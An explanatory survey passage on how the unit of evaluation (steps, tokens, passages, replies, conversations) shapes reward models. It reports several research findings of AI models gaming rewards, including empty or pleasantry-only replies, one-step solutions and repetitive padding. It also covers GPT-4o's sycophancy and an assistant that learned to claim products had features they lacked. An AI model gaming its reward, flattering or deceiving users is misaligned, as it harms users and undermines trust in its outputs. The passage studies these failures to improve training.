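The simplest reward models are Markovian, meaning that the reward for a step depends only on the current state and action. Non-Markovian rewards can also depend on earlier events. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) learns non-Markovian rewards from labels on whole trajectories. *PrefMMT* (2024) uses a transformer to give each step a reward that depends on the steps before it, then puts the sum of these rewards into the usual logistic formula. During policy training, the model computes the reward for the latest step from a sliding window of recent steps. Events before the window can't affect that reward, so the window's length is another choice of evaluation unit.

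Another approach is to keep a summary of the past. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, using a small set of memory states that change when certain events occur. If the agent's state includes the memory, the reward is Markovian again and ordinary reinforcement learning applies. For the date bug, the memory could record whether the code has changed since the last test run, so that the agent earns a reward for testing only after a change. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin account for the past in a similar way, by requiring each moment's rating to include the effects of earlier ones.

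With enough memory, step rewards can reproduce any scoring of whole episodes if each step's reward is the change it makes to the judge's score for the episode so far. The first of the two bets earns 200 or −250, an average of −25. If the first bet wins, the second moves the score from 200 to either 400 or 100. If the first loses, the second moves the score from −250 to either 100 or −500. The second bet adds 50 on average in both cases, so the total is 25, the same as the judge's average score for the pair. An agent that optimises over both bets accepts them, while one that optimises only its next reward refuses the first.

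This method reproduces a judge's mistakes just as faithfully. For the discomfort series 2, 5, 8, 4, the peak-end scores after each value are 2, 5, 8 and 6. The last five minutes lower the score by 2, so an agent trained to minimise the score has a reason to add them. But if the same judge saw only those five minutes, they would score them as 4 points of discomfort, and a model trained on such clips would teach the agent to stop earlier.

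## Steps in mathematical solutions

Researchers can judge a mathematical solution by its final answer, which software can check against a key, or by its steps, which a reader can check line by line. Outcome supervision trains a reward model on whether the final answer is right, while process supervision trains it on whether each step is right. The two kinds of label can disagree even when both are accurate, because two errors in the working sometimes cancel out and give a correct final answer.

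### Judging the answer or judging each step

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Every line of a solution counted as a step. For process labels, people looked for the first line with a major mistake, meaning one that was false or that had to be undone for the solution to succeed. Lines before that one counted as correct, and the rest as incorrect. For outcome labels, software marked every line as correct if the final answer was right and as incorrect otherwise.

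The researchers trained one reward model on outcome labels and another on process labels, then used each model to help choose among 96 attempts at every test problem. The chosen answer was wrong 14.8% of the time with the outcome model and 14.1% with the process model. When the answer was right, the solution contained a wrong step 4.4% of the time with the outcome model and 3.5% with the process model.

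These differences are small, perhaps because the outcome model had learned to approximate process supervision. Its scores agreed better with the human labels for individual lines than with the answer-based labels it was trained on. In a short arithmetic problem, a wrong line usually leads to a wrong answer, and an existing mistake is probably easier to recognise than a future one is to predict. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to this dataset.

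Training directly on final answers seemed to produce worse reasoning than training with a reward model. When a language model given only five worked examples was then trained on final answers, 12.4% of its correct answers came with a wrong step, even though an outcome reward model was used to select among its attempts at test time. This fell to 5.5% when an outcome reward model was also used to select the solutions for training. But the human raters often disagreed, and the first figure would be 2.1% if both raters had to object to a step and 22.8% if one objection were enough.

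Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a much clearer advantage for process supervision on the harder problems of the MATH dataset. They collected 800,000 human labels for steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first mistake in each solution. When given many solutions to choose from, the process model picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of the test problems. Its lead over the outcome model grew with the number of solutions.

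The two models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller comparison on identical ones. They used their large process reward model to label either the steps or the whole solution. Training on step labels gave better results with every amount of data. Both kinds of label came from the same judgments, so the advantage must come from the unit of the label. A step label also carries more information, because it shows where a wrong solution first goes wrong. Reward models therefore learn faster from step labels, but the experiment doesn't show whether the two would still differ with unlimited labels.

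Lightman and colleagues only ranked finished solutions and did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote them. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, says it is unknown how broadly the results apply outside mathematics.

Step scores have kept their advantage for ranking. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which choosing among finished solutions by their step scores consistently improved results. Using step scores for training has been harder. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts when it described the training of its reasoning model R1. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy trained directly on step scores can exploit systematic errors in them.

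Some researchers now try to avoid learned step scores. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a program to check each step against declared input and output types. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to reason about a solution and then predict whether its answer is right. Training rewards only the prediction, but the model also gets better at checking individual steps, which fits what Uesato and colleagues saw in their outcome model.

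### Where a step ends

A written mathematical solution has no built-in step boundaries, unlike an agent's trajectory, which is already divided into turns. The simplest rule is to split the solution at line breaks, and Lightman and colleagues first fine-tuned their model to write one step per line so that this would work. Developers can also tell a model to mark its steps in a set format. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, write that the reward model can then simply score each predefined step.

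Other methods use the model's uncertainty as it wrote to divide a solution into steps. The entropy of a token measures how widely the model spread its probability over the possible next tokens. In *Pinpointing Crucial Steps*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that a model is least certain when it begins a new step. They take the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy, keep those that signal a transition, such as "thus" or "however", and cut there, subject to a minimum distance between cuts and to the ends of sentences. AdaptiveStep, which Zheng and colleagues include in their survey, also uses the model's confidence to place boundaries.

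If a solution is divided into steps at the points where the model is uncertain, two models could write the same solution word for word and have it divided in different places. Training can also move these divisions, because it changes where the model is uncertain. Divisions at line breaks are even easier to move, since the policy writes the line breaks itself. In both cases, the policy that earns the reward also influences the units being evaluated.

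### Splitting a correct step

In a constructed example, a reward model scores the four steps of solution A at 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and the three steps of solution B at 0.8 each. Solution A goes wrong at the end, while B is sound throughout. Now suppose an extra line break splits one of A's good steps in two, and each half scores 0.9.

| Aggregation rule | A | A with a step split | B | Higher score |
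|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.9 | 3.8 | 2.4 | A |
| Mean | 0.725 | 0.76 | 0.8 | B |
| Product | 0.146 | 0.131 | 0.512 | B |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | B |
| Last value | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | B |

Only the sum ranks the wrong solution, A, higher, and the line break increases A's lead. The line break also raises A's mean, which would reach 0.81 and rank A higher once A's correct work filled seven steps instead of three.

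The product has the opposite bias. If B were written in nine steps that still scored 0.8 each, its product would be 0.134, below A's original 0.146. Lightman and colleagues use the product to estimate the probability that every step is correct. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the product doesn't depend on how the solution is divided into steps. When a step with a 90% chance of being correct is split in two, the chance that the first half is correct and the chance that the second is correct given the first must multiply to 0.9, so each might be about 0.95. But if a network gives 0.9 to any ordinary-looking step, long or short, the product will favour solutions with fewer steps.

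Using the last score works here because A's mistake comes at the end. If each score described only its own step, the last one would not reflect a mistake in the middle. With the labels that Uesato and colleagues collected, each score reflects whether every step so far is correct, so the last score covers the whole solution. The right aggregation rule depends on whether the judge was asked about each step alone or about all the steps so far.

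Splitting a good step doesn't change the minimum, but merging steps can. If A's last two steps were merged and the reward model scored the result 0.5 because half of it was right, the minimum would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. Training a policy on the minimum would then reward it for combining mistakes with correct work in long steps.

### What happens when training adds up step scores

When developers use a process reward model to rank finished solutions, they often score each solution by its lowest step score, whereas reinforcement learning normally adds the step rewards together. Cheng and colleagues argue that this mismatch is the main reason training on step scores fails.

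Without discounting, the credit for step t is the sum of its own reward and all later rewards, rₜ + … + rₙ. In one solution produced during training, the first three steps set out how to approach the problem and received credit of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. The next six steps tried to solve it, with some mistakes, and all received negative credit. Even a correct step with a score of 0.90 received negative credit because of the mistakes after it. Training on such examples makes the model more likely to write the opening and less likely to attempt a solution, and the model learned to talk about problems without solving them.

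This failure involves the type of step as well as the number of steps. The reward model correctly scored sensible opening remarks high and mistakes low, but a model trained on these scores can get the high ones and avoid the low ones by stopping before the hard part.

The researchers trained their process reward model on the labels from Lightman and colleagues, then used it to train language models on about 8,000 problems. When they summed the rewards, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before this training to about 30%. Adding final-answer checks on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

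### Training on the worst step

Cheng and colleagues' alternative, PURE, gives a solution credit for its worst step. If step w has the lowest reward, then

credit for step t = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Steps before the worst one share its credit because they led to it. Later steps get no credit because they don't change the minimum. In the example above, every step received a small negative credit, with the largest penalty on the first mistake.

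To use this with ordinary reinforcement learning software, the researchers keep the sum but change the rewards that go into it:

rᵢ* = rᵢ × e^(−rᵢ/T) / (e^(−r₁/T) + … + e^(−rₙ/T))

The number T controls how strongly the lowest reward dominates, and the paper sets it to 0.1. For solution A in the constructed example, the new rewards add up to 0.2019. Splitting one good step raises this total only to 0.2025, whereas it raised the plain sum by 0.9. Solution B's total is 0.8, so the method correctly ranks B above A.

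With this change, training on step scores alone gave an average of 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from training on final answers alone. It also reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% of the training steps. Step scores combined with final answers for a tenth of the problems gave the best average, 53.3%. Most of that improvement comes from AMC23, where the combination scored 82.5% and either signal alone scored 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, the three methods averaged between 45.3% and 46.0%. The combination also came first on two other base models, by 2.0 and 2.7 points, so it probably helps, but less than the 53.3% average suggests. All these scores come from the best version saved during training, so they don't show what happens if training continues.

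#### One long step

Reinforcement learning software usually subtracts a baseline from the reward, so that answers become more likely only if they score above average. Cheng and colleagues first tried subtracting, at every step, the average step reward of the other answers to the same problem. The model learned to write its whole solution as a single, extremely long step.

Suppose three solutions each have step rewards totalling 0.8, and a baseline of 0.2 is subtracted at every step. An eight-step solution ends up with 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.8, a two-step solution with 0.4, and a single-step solution with 0.6. A baseline is harmless when the policy can't affect how often it is subtracted, but here the policy chooses the number of steps. As in the date-bug repair, a constant applied to every step becomes a reward or penalty for length. A single-step solution also defeats the purpose of a process reward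 model, because there are no intermediate steps to check. The researchers solved this by setting the baseline per token, using the same maximum length for every answer.

#### An empty answer

Even with the minimum and the corrected baseline, training on step scores alone failed at about training step 270, when the share of correct answers fell sharply while the step-based reward kept rising. The model being trained had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The reward model processes text from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening could not reflect that no solution followed.

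Scoring a solution by its lowest step score does not stop a policy from replying with only a pleasantry, because a pleasantry contains no bad step. Adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so this scoring can reward a policy for avoiding mistakes by not attempting the problem. Checking final answers does help, since a reply with no solution fails the check. Cheng and colleagues saw this failure in every run that used only step scores, so they recommend including some checked answers.

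Checking the final answer was not always enough either. In another run, with the weight of the step scores doubled, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer, and training collapsed within five updates. The reward model could in principle have detected the repetition, but its training data included no such examples. A repeated line can be correct each time it appears, so detecting repetition requires looking at more than one line, and a check of the final answer ignores the lines entirely.

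### When the model draws the boundaries

Diffusion language models write text in blocks and fill in many tokens of a block at once. With a fixed block length, a boundary can fall in the middle of a calculation. Jiang, Qiu and Huang (2026), in *Break the Block*, instead teach the model to end each block itself by writing a marker. Their method, b1, combines a reward for solving the task with two rewards that depend on the blocks. One is the share of blocks in which the model is more certain than in the block before. The other encourages the model to use several blocks. For K blocks it is

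log(K + 1) / log(11)

up to a maximum of 1 at ten blocks. One block earns 0.29, five earn 0.75, and the eleventh adds nothing.

These rewards come from formulas, not from anyone's judgements, but they show what a policy can do when it controls the unit. If the target is far too high, the model puts markers inside single steps. If nothing controls the number of markers, the model can increase its reward just by writing more of them. In an example from Jiang and colleagues about calculating profit, a model with this control writes two blocks, one for the new value and one for the profit, while a model without it puts a marker after almost every word or number.

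With the cap, learned blocks raised accuracy on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, from 39% with fixed blocks to 59%. This gain depended more on the reward for growing certainty than on the reward for the number of blocks. Removing the certainty reward lowered accuracy to 44%, while removing the reward for the number of blocks lowered it only to 56%. On MATH, replacing the certainty reward with one for the number of valid blocks gave 33.8%, and replacing it with one for short blocks gave 34.4%. Both were about the same as the 34.2% with fixed blocks, compared with 37.4% for b1.

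### Step rewards inside an outcome-based method

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common way to train reasoning models, seems to ignore steps. For each problem, it samples a group of answers and gives each one a single outcome reward. It subtracts the group's average from each reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and applies the result to every token of the answer.

Sullivan and Koller prove that GRPO contains step rewards whenever several answers in a group begin with the same tokens. The credits for those answers add up on the shared opening, which has the same effect as giving the opening the answers' average reward once for each answer. A new step begins where the answers diverge, and the part of an answer that no other answer shares gets that answer's own reward. The proof assumes that training uses each batch for a single update and gives every token equal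 weight.

In one of Sullivan and Koller's examples, six answers have rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, which average 0.42. The third, fourth and fifth answers share an opening, and their rewards average 0.33. The opening therefore gets negative credit, about −0.22, and becomes less likely, even though the best answer starts with it. The penalty counts three times because three answers contain the opening. Sullivan and Koller's correction, λ-GRPO, divides each token's credit by the number of answers that share that token at that point.

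All but 12 of 6,700 groups of six answers had a shared opening. But a group counts even if two answers share only their first token, so this figure is weak evidence of how much of the text receives step credit. The shared portion grew considerably during training as the answers became more alike. In tests on two small models, λ-GRPO beat standard GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons, and on average it reached a higher validation accuracy in less than half the training steps.

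GRPO is a process reward model only in a limited sense. Nobody judges the individual steps, and the step rewards contain no information beyond the outcomes. They estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from a given opening of a solution, so a false step can earn a high reward if most solutions containing it reach that answer.

The steps also depend on which answers the software happens to sample. The same opening can be one step in one group of answers and two in another, if an extra answer branches off halfway through it. This affects λ-GRPO, which weights each token by the number of answers that share it, but not standard GRPO, where the step rewards only redescribe the same update.

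### Merging 447 fragments

Another way to refine GRPO is to give more credit to the steps that the final answer depends on. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Credit Where It's Due*, do this to discourage needlessly long solutions. Their method, RECAP, uses a second language model to mark which earlier steps each step relies on. It gives the final answer a responsibility of 1, then passes this back to the steps the answer relies on, and from those to the steps they rely on. RECAP combines each step's responsibility with how much the step raises the probability of the right answer, and uses the result to adjust GRPO's credit.

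It rescales the adjustments so that their average over all the tokens of a solution stays about the same, so extra steps can't simply add credit. But the boundaries can still change how the credit is distributed. In a constructed example, an answer needs one step that finds both x and y, and that step relies on an earlier one. Both steps get a responsibility of 1. If a blank line separates finding x from finding y, each of the two new steps gets 0.5 while the earlier step still gets 1, so the same text has half as much weight relative to the earlier step as it did before.

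Zhou and colleagues split solutions into steps at blank lines. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this gave about 16 steps of 77 tokens each, which seems reasonable. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long trains of thought, the same rule gave a median of 174 fragments per solution and a maximum of 447. Half of the fragments had 22 tokens or fewer. The annotating model ran out of space on such long lists and failed on about 29% of solutions, which then received no step credit.

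The researchers therefore merged neighbouring short fragments until each solution had no more than a target number of steps. They first tested 14 targets on a fixed set of solutions. Annotation succeeded every time with targets up to 100, 98% of the time at 150, and 88% of the time at 200. They then trained the model briefly with three of the targets.

| Maximum steps per solution | Tokens per step | Successful annotations during training | Accuracy |
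|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 152 | 99.2–99.4% | 61.4% |
| 100 | 87 | 98.6–99.6% | 59.6% |
| 150 | 73 | 95.3–96.3% | 59.0% |

The chosen setting, 50, was also the fastest. Choosing it was a sensible engineering decision, but the results are weak evidence that larger steps teach better reasoning. Each run lasted only four training steps, and with about 510 validation problems, a difference of 2.4 percentage points could easily be chance. The smallest steps also had more failed annotations, so label reliability varied along with step size.

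A separate test gives better evidence that it matters which step gets the credit. When the researchers kept the same responsibility scores but shuffled them among the steps of each solution, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fell from 81.9% to 79.1%.

RECAP roughly halved the number of steps in that model's solutions compared with GRPO, from 9.3 to 4.3. The model could have achieved this just by leaving out blank lines, so Zhou and colleagues also counted equations, whose number does not depend on where steps begin and end. During training, correct solutions became 23.7% shorter and contained 24.5% fewer equations, while the number of tokens per equation hardly changed. People who counted individual operations, such as substitutions and calculations, found the same pattern, so the model was doing less work, not just leaving out blank lines.

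## Tokens, passages, replies and conversations in chat assistants

Most requests to a chat assistant have no final answer that software can check and no steps that a reader can mark right or wrong. Developers usually collect comparisons of whole replies, but they can also score individual tokens or passages, or judge the reply together with the rest of the conversation and what the user does afterwards.

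Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on sale has it. An honest assistant tells the shopper this, while a dishonest one recommends the first television. A reward model could score the word "none", the phrase "none of the three", the whole reply, or the conversation together with the purchase.

### Dividing one preference among many tokens

In *Adaptive Segment-level Reward*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2024) turn preferences between replies into token rewards the same way Christiano and colleagues turned preferences between clips into step rewards.

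Tokens are often too small to judge. A token can be a fragment of a word, and a reward model usually scores it without the text that follows. Li and colleagues give the example "A bee is a kind of fruit, which is incorrect". The sentence as a whole is true, but splitting it at the comma leaves a false statement followed by a correction.

They also report that token rewards often have a variance 10 to 100 times that of whole-reply rewards. Giving every token the reply's reward avoids this noise, but it also rewards the bad parts of a good reply. They express the trade-off as

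error = Σₖ Σₜ (rₜ − rₖ)² + c²K

Here rₜ is the true reward of a token, rₖ is the reward of the unit that contains it, K is the number of units, and c² is the noise in each unit's score. In a constructed example, six tokens have true rewards of 1, 1, 1, −1, −1 and −1, each unit's reward is the average of its tokens' true rewards, and c² is 0.5.

| Division | Mismatch | Noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
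| One unit | 6 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Two units, boundary after the third token | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two units, boundary after the second token | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Six units | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Two units are best if the boundary is in the right place, but worse than single tokens if it is one token off. The formula counts each unit's noise once, however many tokens share its score. If it counted the noise for every token, the noise term would be 3 in every row, so the case for larger units depends on longer stretches being easier to score accurately.

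Li and colleagues start a new passage where the token reward jumps, then train only on passages whose reward has the same sign as the reply's. The trained model's replies beat the starting model's 86% of the time, over 10% better than with ordinary training. Because the method chooses boundaries after seeing the rewards, it needs an extra rule to stop noise from cutting the text too finely.

### Fitting averages and maximising sums

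*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides text into passages without using the rewards. Like some of the methods for mathematical solutions, it starts a new passage where the language model is uncertain, at any token for which the entropy exceeds a cutoff, usually 1.75. But a fixed copy of the original model determines the boundaries, so the policy can move one only by writing different text.

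Yin and colleagues' reward model scores each passage given all the text before it. To train it on preferences between whole replies, they average the passage scores in each reply and put the difference between the averages into the logistic formula. They chose the average because the preferred replies in their data seemed to have better passages on average, and they note that other data may need a different rule. But they then train the policy with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, to maximise the sum of the passage scores.

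Switching from averages to sums changes how long the highest-scoring reply is. In a constructed example, an assistant can write up to six sentences of ten tokens each, with the most useful first. Each token scores 0.9 in the first sentence, then 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1 in the next five.

| Sentences written | Sum over tokens | Mean over tokens | Sum after subtracting 0.4 per token |
|---|---|---|---|
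| 1 | 9 | 0.9 | 5 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.7 | 9 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.6 | 8 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 6 | 24 | 0.4 | 0 |

The sum of the token scores is highest with five sentences, because adding a sentence raises the sum whenever its tokens score above zero. Taking the mean instead, which developers call length normalisation, makes one sentence the optimum. Another sentence raises the mean only if it scores above the average so far, so the reply scores highest when it stops after the best sentence. Subtracting 0.4 from each token's score before summing makes three sentences the optimum.

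When a reward model is fitted to preferences using average scores, the preferences cannot determine how much to subtract from each score, even if the replies differ in length. The developer's adjustment before adding up the scores therefore helps determine how long the replies should be.

Yin and colleagues adjust each score using the mean and spread typical of its position in the reply. Openings such as greetings tend to score low, so subtracting a single overall mean would penalise them heavily and make the assistant impolite. The table compares different adjustments on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts. A language model judges the replies, and the length-controlled win rate corrects for its bias towards long ones.

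| Adjustment to passage scores | Length-controlled win rate | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 2,446 |
| Mean and spread of all passages | 17.3% | 2,420 |
| Mean and spread of final passages | 20.3% | 2,551 |
| Mean and spread by position | 31.1% | 2,257 |

Training on whole replies gave 27.1%, so passage rewards improved on that only with the right adjustment. The undetermined constant can't be the whole explanation, because subtracting the overall mean hardly shortened the replies.

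Reply length also depends on how the software distributes a passage's score among its tokens. The main method divides the score equally. Repeating the full score at every token gives long passages more weight, and it shortened the replies to 1,795 characters. Placing the whole score on one token gives the passage the same total as dividing it equally, yet the replies grew to 2,666 characters. Yin and colleagues suspect that the zeros on the other tokens diluted the strong penalties for rambling.

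### Which unit worked best

The main comparison trained Phi3-mini, a small Microsoft model, with a separate reward model for each unit. All the reward models learned from preferences between whole replies, so the only differences were the unit scored and the way scores were combined.

| Scored unit | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 27.8% | 26.5% | 1,940 |
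| Passage | 31.1% | 34.5% | 2,257 |
| Sentence or clause | 25.6% | 32.9% | 2,626 |
| Whole reply | 27.1% | 29.1% | 2,164 |

Passages had the highest win rate both before and after correction for length. Sentences came second before the correction but last after it, so some of their apparent advantage came from longer replies. On Llama-3-8B, a larger model, passages led tokens by only 1.3 points after the correction, which could easily be chance with 805 prompts.

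Entropy cutoffs from 1.75 to 2.25, which produced passages averaging 10 to 22 tokens, worked much better than a cutoff of 1.5, which produced shorter passages. This fits the idea that very small units are hard to score, although the best size could well differ for code or mathematics.

Yin and colleagues also used their whole-reply reward model to score the partial reply at the end of each passage. The length-controlled win rate fell to 14.4%, below the untrained assistant's 18.9%, and replies shrank to 691 characters. This suggests that a reward model trained on complete chat replies may not give meaningful scores to partial ones. The first section discusses the same question for software repairs.

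In the reverse test, they averaged the passage scores and gave the policy one reward for the whole reply. The win rate was 27.2%, about the same as with an ordinary whole-reply model, so the benefit came from using the passage scores separately during training. But Taranovic and colleagues found that clip totals worked better than step scores for training robot arms, so neither size of unit is always better for training.

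### Length bias without adding up tokens

A reward model that gives one score to the whole reply can still learn to favour a particular length, even though it has no token scores to add up. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics. For each problem, they compared a wrong answer with a correct answer of similar length, about 180 words, and with a padded version of the correct answer that averaged 477 words. A model with no length bias should choose the correct answer equally often in both comparisons.

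All five models showed a significant length bias, but not all in the same direction. The oldest did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length, but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models penalised padding so much that they chose concise wrong answers more often than padded correct ones. Fein and colleagues think developers overcorrected when they selected training data to remove the preference for long replies. People don't always prefer long replies either, and *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test from real votes in which people chose the shorter or less heavily formatted reply.

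In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised length by subtracting 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens while training a small Llama model. The replies became shorter, but they also became more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, while multiple-choice accuracy held steady. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. The penalty had pushed the policy towards another feature that the reward model rewarded, so developers who adjust for length need to check other features too.

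### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the assistant noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Its fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believed that its changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that user feedback had probably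 amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies.

Users give a thumbs-up to a single reply, which is a small unit of evaluation, but OpenAI also named other possible causes of the model's sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI thought that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

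Other failures explain why OpenAI released the update anyway. None of its deployment tests tracked sycophancy. The general tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results.

Who judges the reply also matters. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI training, suggests that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply. A stranger judging the same reply might be less pleased by flattery aimed at someone else. OpenAI didn't say what unit its main reward signal scored. If it scored single replies, as is usual, then one reply-level signal had been restraining sycophancy while another encouraged it, so the unit alone can't explain what went wrong.

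The timing also suggests that the new signal was not the only cause. According to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), The Star's reprint of a New York Times investigation, OpenAI's leaders were already receiving puzzling emails in March from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

A longer unit might not have prevented the release. The Decoder, summarising the same investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success at OpenAI. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns about the model, but Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* reports that others overruled them when trials showed that users kept coming back. A return rate covers far more than one reply, but users can return because they enjoy being flattered. Return rates are also different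 from long-term usefulness, which OpenAI later wrote that it was working to measure better, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

### Asking again after the purchase

The shopper who rates advice about televisions right after the conversation has to guess how the purchase will turn out, mostly from evidence the assistant supplied. People in the delivery game also had to estimate the future, but the van couldn't mislead them about it.

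Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the shopper, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. If a false recommendation makes the shopper 90% sure that the television is suitable, the shopper expects it to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The honest reply leads to no purchase, so it is worth 0 and ranks lower. Once the television arrives and proves unsuitable, the false recommendation is worth −1 and the honest reply ranks higher.

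Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested whether judging interactions after the outcome, rather than before it, improves training. Their assistants gave advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each scenario, the assistant had a table of three options with their prices and features, while the simulated user had to ask about them. A larger language model played the user, simulated the outcome and compared interactions, either before or after the outcome was revealed. Each task had 10,000 comparisons for training.

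True utility was −1 if the user chose a product that didn't meet their requirement, 0 if they chose nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. When Llama-2-7B learned from immediate feedback on its shopping advice, satisfaction rose but true utility fell below zero. The assistant learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When it learned from feedback given after the outcome, both measures rose.

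Liang and colleagues trained two versions of Llama-3-8B directly on simulated comparisons, without a separate reward model. They then had 200 people shop with the help of one of the two versions. The people rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then return the product. The regret rate in the table comes from these returns and is a different measure from the regret of a segment.

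| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first rating would think the two assistants were equally good. The training methods differed mainly in what the judge knew when giving feedback, so this is strong evidence that where the judged unit ends can matter. But the task is unusually favourable to the method, because the outcome depends on a table of product features and is therefore easy to simulate.

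The simulated outcome does not depend on what the assistant said about the product, so a false claim cannot improve it. Liang and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to deceive even if the simulation is inaccurate. But an inaccurate simulation could still reward bad advice. The consequences of advice about a career or an illness are also much harder to simulate than those of a purchase, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations.

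### Credit for turns in a supportive conversation

In some conversations, a reply is meant to change the user's state, and its benefit may appear only several turns later. In *MICA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) train assistants to give emotional support to simulated users in conversations of up to 30 turns. After each reply, a judge model estimates how far the user's needs for three kinds of empathy are from being met. The reward for each turn is the reduction in that distance.

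If the distance goes from 10 to 6, then 7, then 3, the rewards are 4, −1 and 4. Without discounting, the distances in between cancel, as in potential shaping, and the total is 7. Merging two turns would then leave the total unchanged, provided a judge who read both together would place the user at the same distance. Zhang and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.95, so the distances don't fully cancel in their case. Rewarding the assistant for the current distance rather than the change in it would make the second reply look good just because the first one had helped.

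MICA gives equal weight to two kinds of credit for each reply. One is based on the reply's own reward, and the other on the discounted total of that reward and all later ones. Zhang and colleagues compared MICA with GRPO, which added up the same rewards into one score for the whole conversation, and with a method that used only each reply's own reward. The table gives scores on EMPA, a test of emotional support in long conversations.

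| Model | Before training | One score per conversation | Each turn's own reward | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

MICA did best on all four models, so training benefits from information about which replies helped, even when the aim is a better conversation. Replacing the judge model during training changed the average EMPA score by at most 2.7 points. However, the researchers adapted their training environment from EMPA, and gains on two other tests of emotional intelligence were much smaller. The users were simulated, so the results don't show whether real people would feel better a week later.

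Giving more weight to later rewards also made the conversations longer. Longer conversations may be what a distressed user needs, but a developer cannot tell from length alone whether users are getting more support or becoming dependent on it.

### The price of a longer unit

Like longer clips, whole conversations yield fewer labels from the same amount of material, and each label gives less information about any one reply. Suppose a feature adds the same amount to the value of every reply that has it, and all other differences between replies are independent. If judges rate a conversation by adding up the values of its ten replies without error, the variance due to the feature and the variance due to everything else are both ten times as large as for a single reply. A conversation rating is then about as informative about the feature as a single reply rating, even though the judge has read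 ten times as much. It could be less informative if the judge follows something like the peak-end rule and gives a warm goodbye more weight than the advice.

These drawbacks are worth accepting when the important consequences appear late, as in the television example. Developers can reduce them by scoring each turn, as MICA does, but someone or something must then judge the user's state after every reply.

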